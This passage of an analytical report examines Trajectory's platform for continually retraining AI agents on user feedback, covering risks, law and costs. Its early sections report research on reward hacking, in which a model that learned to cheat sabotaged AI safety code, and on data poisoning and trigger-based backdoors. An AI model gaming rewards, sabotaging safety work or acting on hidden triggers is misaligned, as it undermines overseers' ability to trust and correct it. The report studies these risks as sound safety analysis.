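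Reward hacking can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

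Cursor's Composer learned two cheats from its reward, but Cursor hasn't reported any wider change in Composer's behaviour. The cheats were mild compared with secretly planting security flaws. Still, a company that finds its agent cheating should correct the reward and also test the agent on tasks outside its job.

Further training may not fully repair a model that has become misaligned. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that one model, after narrow training with a LoRA adapter, described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture it was given. A judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model's answer to the same prompt was judgmental and relied on stereotypes, and it scored 55. This is only one example, but it suggests that training on harmless data can reduce misalignment without removing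 it.

### Keeping old skills

The loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. When Thomson Reuters tried fairly simple LoRA training on commercial models, the models improved at the targeted tasks but their other capabilities deteriorated, according to Lorica (2026) in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. In Trajectory's unstable training runs on long tasks, models also began to lose the formatting habits they had learned in instruction training, according to AI Engineer. A law firm could end up with an agent that finds every amendment but no longer produces a usable table.

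How much a model forgets depends partly on the training method. Khan, Liu and colleagues note in *TMS* that reinforcement learning generally preserves a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards fixed answers that it might never have written, whereas reinforcement learning on its own fresh attempts strengthens what it already does. This is partly why Wolfe is optimistic about continual learning in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*. But SDPO also learns from the model's own attempts, and *Denser neq Better* found that it doesn't prevent forgetting.

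Another remedy is to mix older material into the new training data. Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that models became substantially safer when safety examples made up just 3% of their training data, but refused harmless requests when there were too many. A customer that lacks the original training data can have the original model answer a broad set of requests and mix in its answers instead. This costs little, but it protects only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to include.

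Small losses are easy to miss if a company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model refuses all 300 requests in a safety test, and each weekly update loses 0.5% of the remaining refusals. The first update costs one or two refusals, which looks like noise. After a year the model refuses

300 × 0.995⁵² ≈ 231

of them. Comparing every version with the original model would reveal the decline within a couple of months. The company could also train each new adapter from the original model on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from last week's adapter. That takes more computing, but no update then inherits the damage done by previous ones. If something does go wrong, LoRA makes recovery easy, because the original weights are still there.

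### Hostile users

Someone who wants to change the agent's behaviour could give it misleading feedback, which researchers call data poisoning. A dishonest seller might want a shopping assistant to favour its products, and a fraudster might want a support agent to approve refunds too readily. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues showed that a single user who could only send prompts and vote answers up or down could change a model's behaviour for everyone else.

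The risk from poisoned feedback depends on who can give feedback and whose model it changes. A law firm knows its lawyers and can dismiss them, so it is much safer than a shop whose agent learns from anonymous visitors. Giving each customer a separate adapter also helps, because poisoned feedback from one customer's users then affects only that customer's model. Trajectory would lose some of that protection if it pooled lessons across customers, which would be tempting if, for example, every customer's agent misused the same tool.

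A simple defence is to limit how much one account can contribute. Suppose 199 honest users make five corrections each in a week and one hostile user makes 300. The hostile user supplies 300 of 1,295 corrections, or 23%. With a limit of ten per account, the share falls to 10 out of 1,005, or 1%. This works well for common tasks but badly for rare ones, where one person may supply all the feedback. For rare tasks, the platform could wait until a second person agrees or an expert has checked the correction before training on it.

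Filtering individual examples can also help. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tries to estimate how much each training example endangers a model's safeguards, which would let a company remove the worst ones even when they look harmless. But *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites attacks in which every training example looks harmless, and others in which the model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. A reviewer reading examples one at a time could miss the first kind, and a standard test of the finished model could miss the second.

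Human approval before release therefore won't stop a poisoned update unless the tests cover the behaviour the attacker changed. If an attack is discovered later, a record of which traces went into each version can help the company remove the attacker's traces and retrain from a version that predates them.

### Learning from data that nobody may train on

Honest feedback may be off limits for training too. The lease belongs to the tenant, who gave it to a law firm. The firm put it into software from a company like Harvey, which may use Trajectory to train its model. The contracts along this chain often forbid training on such data. The *Terms of Use Artificial Intelligence Features* of TrustArc, a privacy company, bar it from using customers' data for "AI model training, model improvement, or any similar purpose" beyond the authorised use of the features. Ajax's *Privacy Policy* bars Ajax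 and its AI suppliers from using the data to "train or fine-tune any AI model".

Customers have good reasons to insist on this. Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to other users. A firm can delete a document from a database, but removing its influence from a model usually means retraining. Even an adapter used by only one law firm is a problem, because firms often have to keep some clients' affairs from the lawyers who act for others, and a model trained on all the firm's leases could reveal one client's information to another client's lawyers.

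At Sequoia's event, Karanam said Trajectory was already working around such limits with customers. He described a way to avoid training on a customer's original data, which involves sampling its distribution, generating synthetic data, and comparing the two distributions to see whether the synthetic data is realistic. With leases, for example, software might find that 30% have at least two amendments and that one amendment in eight changes a deadline. A language model would write fictional leases with the same pattern, and Trajectory would train the agent on those.

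If the generator doesn't copy from the originals, the trained model can't reproduce a real tenant's lease, because it wasn't trained on one. That removes the most obvious danger, but information can still leak. A generator that works from real examples may reproduce a name or an unusual clause. The statistics of the synthetic set can also reveal information. If it includes leases for aircraft hangars, someone could infer that the firm has a client with a hangar. The comparison step may make leaks more likely, since it rewards synthetic data for resembling the real data.

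Privacy also conflicts with usefulness. The corrections that would teach the agent most are often unusual, and unusual details are the most likely to identify a client. Synthetic leases that include only common patterns are safer, but they leave out much of the experience that Trajectory wants companies to stop throwing away.

Synthetic data can also pass behavioural traits from the model that wrote it to the model trained on it, even when the data seems unrelated to those traits. *Safety Offset Learning* cites this finding from Cloud and colleagues (2025). In their experiments, this happened mainly when both models came from the same base model, which could well be the case if a company has its own model write the practice leases.

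Sonya Huang of Sequoia had asked Karanam about differential privacy, which is a stricter idea. A calculation is differentially private if its result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included. In its basic form, for two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, every possible result must satisfy

P(result from *D*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result from *D′*).

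The number ε sets how strict the guarantee is. At 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At 1, the limit is about 2.7 times, and at 8 it is almost 3,000 times, which is a very weak guarantee.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Suppose the software counts one hangar lease. With ε at 1, it would typically add or subtract one or two, so nobody could tell whether the true figure was one or zero. The same noise makes almost no difference to a count of 400 leases with amended deadlines. Synthetic data would have the same guarantee if its generator were given only these noisy counts, but not if it were given the original leases, even if the output looked fictional.

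The privacy guarantee also depends on whose data counts as one record. If the software protects each lease separately with ε at 0.1, a client with 200 leases has a combined ε of 20. The limit is then a factor of about 485 million, so the guarantee does almost nothing to hide whether that client is in the data.

Karanam didn't claim that Trajectory's method is differentially private. A customer should ask what data the generator has access to, whether anyone has tried to recover real documents from its output, and what ε is, if there is one. The customer should also reread its contracts. Measuring the distribution of client data to train a better model sounds a lot like "model improvement", so wording like TrustArc's might forbid it. Ajax's narrower wording leaves more room to argue that synthetic data is allowed.

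### Traces from a closed model

A company that has its customers' permission to train on their traces may still need permission from an AI developer. Many products ran on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic before their makers considered training one, so that model generated the memos in their old traces. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that both developers' terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Malde also briefly mentioned restrictions on distilling closed models into open ones when he explained distillation in his talk.

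Whether a lease agent competes with a general chatbot depends on the contract's wording and perhaps on a court. A company could argue that its agent only drafts leases. The closed model's developer could reply that the company trained the agent to stop paying for the closed model, and that lawyers also use closed models for leases.

The risk varies with the part of the trace. Training an open model to imitate memos that a closed model wrote is clearly use of the closed model's outputs. The lawyer's instruction and the lease did not come from the closed model. Her edited memo mixes her work with the model's, and may keep 2,000 words of its text with only one date changed. A written criterion such as "use the latest amendment" is probably safer, because it records her judgement. The same question arises when a closed model grades attempts during training, because its grades are outputs too.

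A cautious company would get written permission from the developer, or use the old traces only to learn what tasks its users have and then have an open model attempt those tasks from scratch. Traces recorded after the switch to an open model raise fewer problems, though the open model's licence still applies. Trajectory may therefore get less training data in its first months with a new customer than the size of the customer's archive suggests.

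### Who answers for the retrained model

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to, among other things, document how it was made and publish a summary of its training data. A company that retrains someone else's model may become a provider itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and the new training data. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

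The one-third figure is a rough indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields says the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, meaning the most powerful ones, and a third of 10²³ for others.

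Ordinary post-training uses far less compute than the main threshold. For example, training a model with 55 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, at about six operations per active weight per token. Each update on a billion tokens then takes about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or one twenty-thousandth as many.

The Commission's FAQ doesn't address whether repeated updates count together toward a threshold. The table shows how long it would take to cross each threshold if they did.

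| Threshold | Updates needed | At one a week | At one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of this model's original training | About 6,700 | 128 years | 9 months |
| Fallback for a model with systemic risk | About 10,000 | 194 years | 14 months |
| Fallback for other models | About 100 | 2 years | 4 days |

The question hardly matters for weekly updates unless a company has to use the lowest fallback. Most companies can avoid the fallback because developers of open-weight models often publish enough to estimate how much computing the original training used. If Trajectory reaches hourly updates on this scale, as it hopes to, the question could matter within a year. Generating practice attempts also takes computing, so the real totals might be higher.

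The original developer doesn't face this problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Nvidia could therefore update Nemotron every hour and the Commission would still consider it the same model, but a customer who did the same might eventually create a new one.

If a retrained model crossed the line, the customer would probably be the provider, not Trajectory. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give the example of a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market, and they treat that company as the provider. Harvey would fit that description if it sold a Trajectory-trained model under its own name. The answer could be different if Trajectory supplied a finished model to several customers.

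Separate rules cover AI systems, meaning products built on models. A company takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes or substantially modifies a system for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). These duties don't depend on the amount of computing used, so a company that retrained a support agent to sort job applications could take them on after one small update. Most of the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027.

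The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A tenant who loses the right to leave because a memo had the wrong date would normally seek compensation from the law firm, which gave the advice and should have checked it. Whether the firm could recover anything from Harvey, or Harvey from Trajectory, would depend on their contracts. Retraining makes such disputes harder to resolve because each company could blame another's contribution, whether Nvidia's original weights, Trajectory's training or the corrections from the firm's own lawyers.

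### What Trajectory promises

On its homepage, Trajectory promises customers control over the training data, approval of each update and the ability to audit every training run. These are the right controls to offer, and they leave decisions to the company that knows its users and contracts, but they also give that company much of the responsibility. A customer that checks only an update's legal accuracy before approving it will find it hard to complain later that the model answers requests it used to refuse.

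Trajectory promises too much when it says on its homepage that customers can see "exactly what the system learned", because nobody can yet determine that from a large model's weights. An audit trail can still usefully show which traces went into a training run and how test scores changed. Trajectory also says that it trains continuously and deploys improvements "automatically", then says a few lines later that nothing deploys without the customer. Both can be true if only the steps before and after approval are automatic, but a buyer should check the default setting.

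The company is SOC 2 certified, which means an outside auditor has examined its controls in areas such as security. The audit is relevant to whether a stranger could steal the traces, but not to whether a retrained model still refuses dangerous requests.

Trajectory doesn't appear to have published any safety tests of the models it has trained, and its results for Nemotron cover only legal tasks. It may well run safety tests privately. A basic test would cost little. Trajectory could give the original and retrained models the same harmful requests, harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and general tasks, then publish the differences in each category. Nemotron would be a good place to start because anyone can download the original model and check its scores.

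Customers will also need to keep old versions. If the tenant sues in two years, the law firm will want to know what the agent did in the week it wrote the memo, and by then the model may have gone through a hundred updates. Storing the adapters is easy because each is just under a gigabyte, so a year of weekly versions would take up about 50 gigabytes. The firm would also need the base model, the harness and the documents as they were that week, and people will probably forget to save the harness.

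## Why would a company buy this, and can the business last?

In his talk at Sequoia's event, Karanam promised that continual learning would give companies faster, better and cheaper models right away, and later a product that keeps improving as people use it. The savings are easier to check because several suppliers have published costs.

### What the buyer hopes to get

Sequoia lists cost first among the reasons it has seen companies move to their own models. Ordinary software costs little to serve to one more customer, but every task an AI product performs requires computing that the company must pay for, so costs rise with use. According to Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*, Harvey has processed about 13 trillion tokens. At that volume, a price cut of $1 per million tokens would save $13 million. Qiao, whose company sells post-training, said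 in *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* that finance chiefs at some large companies were blocking AI features because of the cost, and that post-training could cut it by a factor of 5 to 10.

Another reason to buy is control, since the developer of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or launch a competing product. Sequoia's slogan is "not your weights, not your product", and its guide cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who complains that companies give the big laboratories their knowledge as well as their money. Owning the weights solves only part of this problem, because the company still needs somebody to run the model and depends on Nvidia, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) or another developer to release the next one.

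A company that runs an open-weight model can also read and keep all the text the model writes while working through a problem, whereas closed models often return only a summary. *Local Models* (Abdallah, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping these traces among the advantages of open models. In the lease case, the full text might show that the agent opened the second amendment and decided it didn't apply, which calls for a different fix than if the agent had never opened it. The text is useful evidence but not proof, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer.

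A product that improves with use could help a company fend off competitors. Qiao points out that a coding agent can now copy an application from a screenshot, so the application itself protects a company less than it used to. A model trained on years of users' corrections is harder to copy. But this only works for companies that already have users, and she advises starting on a closed model and post-training once the product has found its market.

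The most convincing savings so far come from narrow, repetitive work. Harvey's Review Table pulls facts from up to 10,000 documents at a time into a grid. In Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, a GLM-5.2 model that Harvey trained with Applied Compute beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 on citation quality, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. Harvey and Engram, a startup that works on memory for AI models, also trained a small model to search a law firm's past work. The model did about as well as leading closed models and cost 90% less per query.

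### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Harvey has said that the Nemotron 3 Ultra model Trajectory post-trained costs roughly an eighth to a fiftieth as much per token as two closed models. ZenML, summarising Trajectory's own post, says it costs at least ten times less to run. But customers pay for finished work, and the cost of that is

cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / share of attempts that succeed.

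A cheap model can lose much of its advantage if it uses more tokens or fails more often. Suppose an attempt costs $8 with a closed model and $1 with an open one that charges an eighth of the price per token. If the open model needs 2.3 times as many tokens, its cost rises to $2.30. If it also succeeds half as often, it costs the equivalent of $4.60, and the saving falls from 88% to 43%.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found Nemotron 3 Ultra generating 2.3 times as many output tokens as the median comparable model, so the factor of 2.3 is not a comparison with those two closed models. NVIDIA claims that the model uses fewer tokens, making its cost per task up to 30% lower, based on two tests of coding and computer use. Both can be true, since a model may use few tokens on one kind of work and many on another. Training can also change the number of tokens. When Harvey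 trained Tenet, it rewarded attempts that used fewer tokens for equally good work, and it says this improved performance while keeping cost stable.

Fireworks has published the most useful comparison. It ran several systems on the same 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and estimated each system's bill from list prices. The last column is that bill divided by the number of tasks on which the system met every criterion.

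| System | Cost of 100 tasks | Fully completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $954 | 14 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | $560 | 11 | $51 |
| GLM-5.1, with Opus 4.7 as an adviser | $368 | 18 | $20 |
| GLM-5.1 alone | $121 | 12 | $10 |
| Kimi K2.6, post-trained | $84 | 15 | $5.60 |
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | $75 | 11 | $6.80 |

The differences in cost are far too big to be luck, but the differences in completed tasks could be, since two equally good systems could easily end up four tasks apart. Fireworks also makes its money from running and training open models, so it had reason to choose a comparison that favours them.

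### When a project pays for itself

If a project costs *F* dollars and then saves *s* dollars on every task, it pays for itself after *F* / *s* tasks. The system with the adviser cost $586 less than Opus over 100 tasks, or $5.86 less per task. At that saving, an assumed $200,000 project would need

200,000 / 5.86 ≈ 34,000 tasks.

A product that handles 500 tasks a day would reach that number in about ten weeks, while one that handles 50 a day would take almost two years.

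The result depends heavily on what the company would otherwise have used.

| Change | Saving per task | Tasks needed to recover $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From Opus to GLM-5.1 with the adviser | $5.86 | 34,000 |
| From Opus to post-trained Kimi | $8.70 | 23,000 |
| From GLM-5.1 with the adviser to post-trained Kimi | $2.84 | 70,000 |
| From untrained Kimi to post-trained Kimi | −$0.09 | Never |

The last row weakens the case for post-training as a way to save money. Nearly all the saving came from switching away from the closed model, which any company can do without training anything. The training mainly improved accuracy, unless the four extra completed tasks were luck.

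Accuracy could easily be worth more than the computing. If a perfect memo saves a lawyer an hour, four more perfect memos in every 100 tasks are worth $5 per task when the lawyer's time is worth $125 an hour, and $40 when it is worth $1,000. But nobody knows in advance which 15 of the 100 memos will be perfect, so the lawyer has to check them all, and the real saving is probably smaller.

The list prices may also understate the cost of running the trained model, because they are based on many customers sharing the chips, and a customised model may need chips of its own. At 5,000 tasks a month, Opus would cost $47,700 and the post-trained Kimi $4,200 at list prices, so the project would pay for itself in 4.6 months. If the company instead had to reserve eight chips at an assumed $5 an hour each, they would cost $28,800 a month and payback would take 10.6 months. At 3,000 tasks a month, the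 project would never pay for itself, because the chips would cost slightly more than Opus. This is why sharing one base model among many customers' adapters matters so much for Trajectory's smaller customers.

The $200,000 might be high for a small adapter, but it is much too low for a project like Tenet. Running about 150 chips for two months takes 216,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.1 million at the same assumed price, excluding lawyers and researchers. Recovering that at $5.86 a task would take about 184,000 tasks.

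### Paying for the expensive model only when it helps

The system that cost $368 involved no post-training. GLM-5.1 did the searching and drafting and could consult Opus 4.7 when uncertain. It did so an average of 0.83 times per task, usually while checking its work. Consulting Opus added $2.47 per task compared with using GLM-5.1 alone, or about $3 per consultation, including GLM's extra work in response. Using Opus for the whole task cost $9.54.

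This is a form of model routing, which means sending each piece of work to the cheapest model that can do it well. A router is often a separate program that sorts requests before any model sees them, but here the cheap model itself determined when to call another model for help. Routing is becoming a business. *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the startup TrustedRouter as one of a growing number of firms that aim to cut AI costs and make businesses less dependent on any one developer.

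For many companies, routing is sensible to try first. It needs no training data, and a company can undo it in an afternoon. Fireworks has released a later version of its adviser as a single free file. In *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey's president, Pereyra, recommends finding where an open model can replace a closed one, then routing some of the other queries to open models, and only then post-training. Even Karanam told Sequoia's audience to experiment with routers.

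Post-training is still useful alongside routing, because a better cheap model needs the expensive one less often. Training can also improve the decision about when to consult the expensive model, and Harvey has worked with Fireworks on teaching GLM-5.1 to use a stronger model as an adviser. But routing lowers the most a careful buyer should pay Trajectory, because the fair comparison is with the best system the buyer could assemble from untrained models. In the table, payback against that system took 70,000 tasks.

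### What happens when a better model comes out

A company may spend months training a model on its own work, only for the next general model to do that work better. Pereyra said post-training wasn't worth it in the past for this reason, though he agrees with Sequoia that today's open models have changed that. Starting from a better open model produces a better custom model, but the next general model may still outperform it.

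In June 2026, for example, Harvey announced that a version of GLM-5.1 it had trained with Applied Compute passed more rubric criteria than Claude Opus 4.8. The next month, Artificial Analysis launched its version of the benchmark and reported that GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, fully completed 7.5% of tasks without Harvey's training, the same share as Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, a new closed model, fully completed 14.2%. Law firms and their suppliers did not have to pay for training to get either improvement.

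How long a custom model stays ahead depends partly on how fast free alternatives arrive. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are a little longer than Kimi's 93 days. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months.

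Suppose post-training makes an open model as good as today's best closed model at one job. If the lag stays at 93 days and applies to that job, the company could download an equally good model in about three months, with no custom training. To recover $200,000 before then at $5.86 a task, it would have to run about 370 tasks a day. A company that will only use American models would have 177 days and need about 190 tasks a day, though it would start from a weaker model. Legal or support work may not follow the general index, so these figures are rough, but a custom model is probably a short-lived asset unless somebody keeps updating it.

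Trajectory replies that renewing it is cheap. The company can reuse the examples, rubrics and training recipe with each new model release. Trajectory's quick move from one Nemotron model to the next is evidence for this. If the first project costs $200,000 and each repeat costs $30,000, a repeat pays for itself after about 5,100 tasks, or ten days at 500 tasks a day. The objection is then a reason to buy a platform instead of a single project, because the customer will need to retrain several times a year.

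The reply is weaker if the gains shrink as the base models improve. Newer models will probably do some of what the early legal models learned, such as saving the finished file, without being taught. Knowledge specific to one customer, such as how a firm's partners want a memo organised, should keep its value because a general model won't have it, however capable it becomes. But a good written instruction may convey much of that knowledge.

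The closed laboratories can learn from feedback too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users, who far outnumber Harvey's. Pereyra said Harvey also shares data with the laboratories because better closed models improve its product. This makes sense for Harvey, which sells both closed and open models, but it doesn't help a supplier whose business depends on open models.

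The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make tasks very cheap once they can do them. If he is right, Trajectory's best market is high-volume work that stays the same for years, such as sorting documents or handling returns. Karanam was most excited about tasks at the edge of what models can do, but those are the tasks that the next closed model is most likely to solve for a customer. Trajectory's work on harnesses for closed models is a partial hedge, because customers could still use it if they went back to renting those models.

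### Who else sells it

Trajectory's rivals overlap with it in different places.

| Supplier | What it mainly sells | Most suitable buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | A repeating loop from user feedback to a retrained model | AI product companies with steady feedback |
| Applied Compute | Custom models built with its own researchers | Companies that want a finished specialist model |
| Fireworks | Running open models, and training them | Almost anyone, from research teams to beginners |
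| Baseten | Running models reliably, with training tools added | Companies whose first worry is the live service |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker, a programming interface for training | Researchers who write their own training code |
| Prime Intellect | Computing power, open training software and practice environments | Technical teams that want to control the details |
| Bespoke Labs | Training data and practice environments | Teams that already have somewhere to train |
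| OpenAI, Google and other large laboratories | Customisation of some of their own models | Companies content not to own the weights |

Fireworks looks like the most dangerous of these competitors. Qiao described three levels of service. Cursor and Cognition, which have strong research teams, get low-level access and control the training themselves. Companies with ordinary machine learning engineers get a simpler toolkit, and others can work with Fireworks' own researchers. Fireworks also runs the finished models, so it already handles the traffic that a feedback loop would learn from, whereas Trajectory relies on Baseten to run models. The large laboratories are also a threat because they may sell specialist models directly. Artificial Analysis now lists one called Astra for Law, apparently a legal version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

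Most of these companies also have more money than Trajectory, which has raised $60 million in all. Applied Compute advertises a single round of $80 million, led by Kleiner Perkins. Fireworks raised $250 million in October 2025 and has since raised more, Baseten raised $300 million in January 2026, and Thinking Machines Lab started with about $2 billion in 2025. Prime Intellect is the exception. It announced a round of only $15 million in early 2025. A well-funded supplier can sell training at a loss to win the more lucrative work of running the model afterwards.

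Sequoia, Trajectory's lead investor, has also invested in Fireworks, which the profile page of Sequoia partner Huang calls the leading "own your intelligence" platform. Sequoia therefore benefits whether Trajectory or Fireworks wins as a supplier. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins have both invested in Harvey too, so Harvey shares an investor with each of the three companies that trained models on its legal benchmark.

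Unlike most of its competitors, Trajectory built its product around users' corrections from the start. But Fireworks or Baseten could add something similar, and Trajectory, with only 18 people, would have to stay ahead of them in research to keep its product distinctive.

### Harvey's many suppliers

Harvey, Trajectory's best-known customer, also works with several other suppliers. Pereyra named five outside research partners: Trajectory for the Nemotron models, Fireworks for the adviser system, Baseten for making long contexts cheaper to process, Engram for firms' accumulated knowledge, and Applied Compute for document review. Harvey also does more and more training itself, using interfaces like Tinker. Pereyra said Harvey didn't pick a single supplier because it had more projects than any one partner could handle, and because each partner was betting on a different approach.

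Harvey chose Fireworks for Tenet, its first model of its own. In the announcement, Harvey thanked seven partners, including Baseten, Engram and Applied Compute, but not Trajectory. Trajectory had already trained two models for Harvey, but that did not guarantee it the work on Tenet. The two companies may still be working together, because the Nemotron work was a separate project.

Harvey can change suppliers easily because it owns nearly everything that would be hard to replace. It wrote the benchmark, the rubrics and the practice tasks, and it gives each supplier a copy. Its software already runs models from several developers, with fallbacks if one fails, and Pereyra said his team treats a post-trained model like any other new model it tests. Harvey gives more work to suppliers that do well and loses a few weeks when one does badly. Leaving Trajectory would be even easier if customers truly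 own their weights, as it pitches, because they could take them elsewhere.

Most companies aren't in Harvey's position, with a research team and software that took four years to build. A firm on Trajectory's waitlist may have neither. After a year as a customer, its history of corrections, generated criteria, test results and approved versions might all be in Trajectory's system, so switching would be a nuisance even if the contract allowed it. Customers with the fewest engineers would probably find it hardest to leave, but they also tend to have the least traffic and therefore the least to gain from the platform. The best customers may be companies in between, with thousands of tasks a day but no wish to hire researchers. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many there are.

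The data's owner is in a stronger position than the platform's owner, but may not be Trajectory's direct customer. Harvey can't train on its clients' documents, so it trains on fictional ones, and Pereyra admits that these still don't match what people do with the product. A model that is excellent at reviewing a fictional company's contracts may be worse at drafting an email. The data that would fix this mismatch belongs to the law firms and their clients. Pereyra called some form of continual learning "the endgame". He expects the valuable data to be in firms' private work, and he expects Harvey to help each firm train its own system on it.

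That plan would suit Trajectory well. Hundreds of law firms would each need an adapter that keeps learning from new matters without leaking anything to other firms, and few would have the staff to run the training. A one-off project couldn't provide continuous training, and replacing the supplier would mean moving every firm's history at once. But Harvey might decide that this work is too central to its product to buy from outside, which is what Sequoia and Trajectory have been telling it.

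Trajectory could still build an advantage its customers lack by learning from many training runs which settings work for which models and tasks. That knowledge would improve the agent that sets the controls on its platform, and Trajectory could gather it without pooling anyone's documents. Fireworks is gathering the same kind of knowledge from more customers. A buyer can limit its risk by asking for the right to export its adapters, criteria, traces and version records in a form another supplier can use. If Trajectory agrees, it will have to keep that customer through its prices and results.
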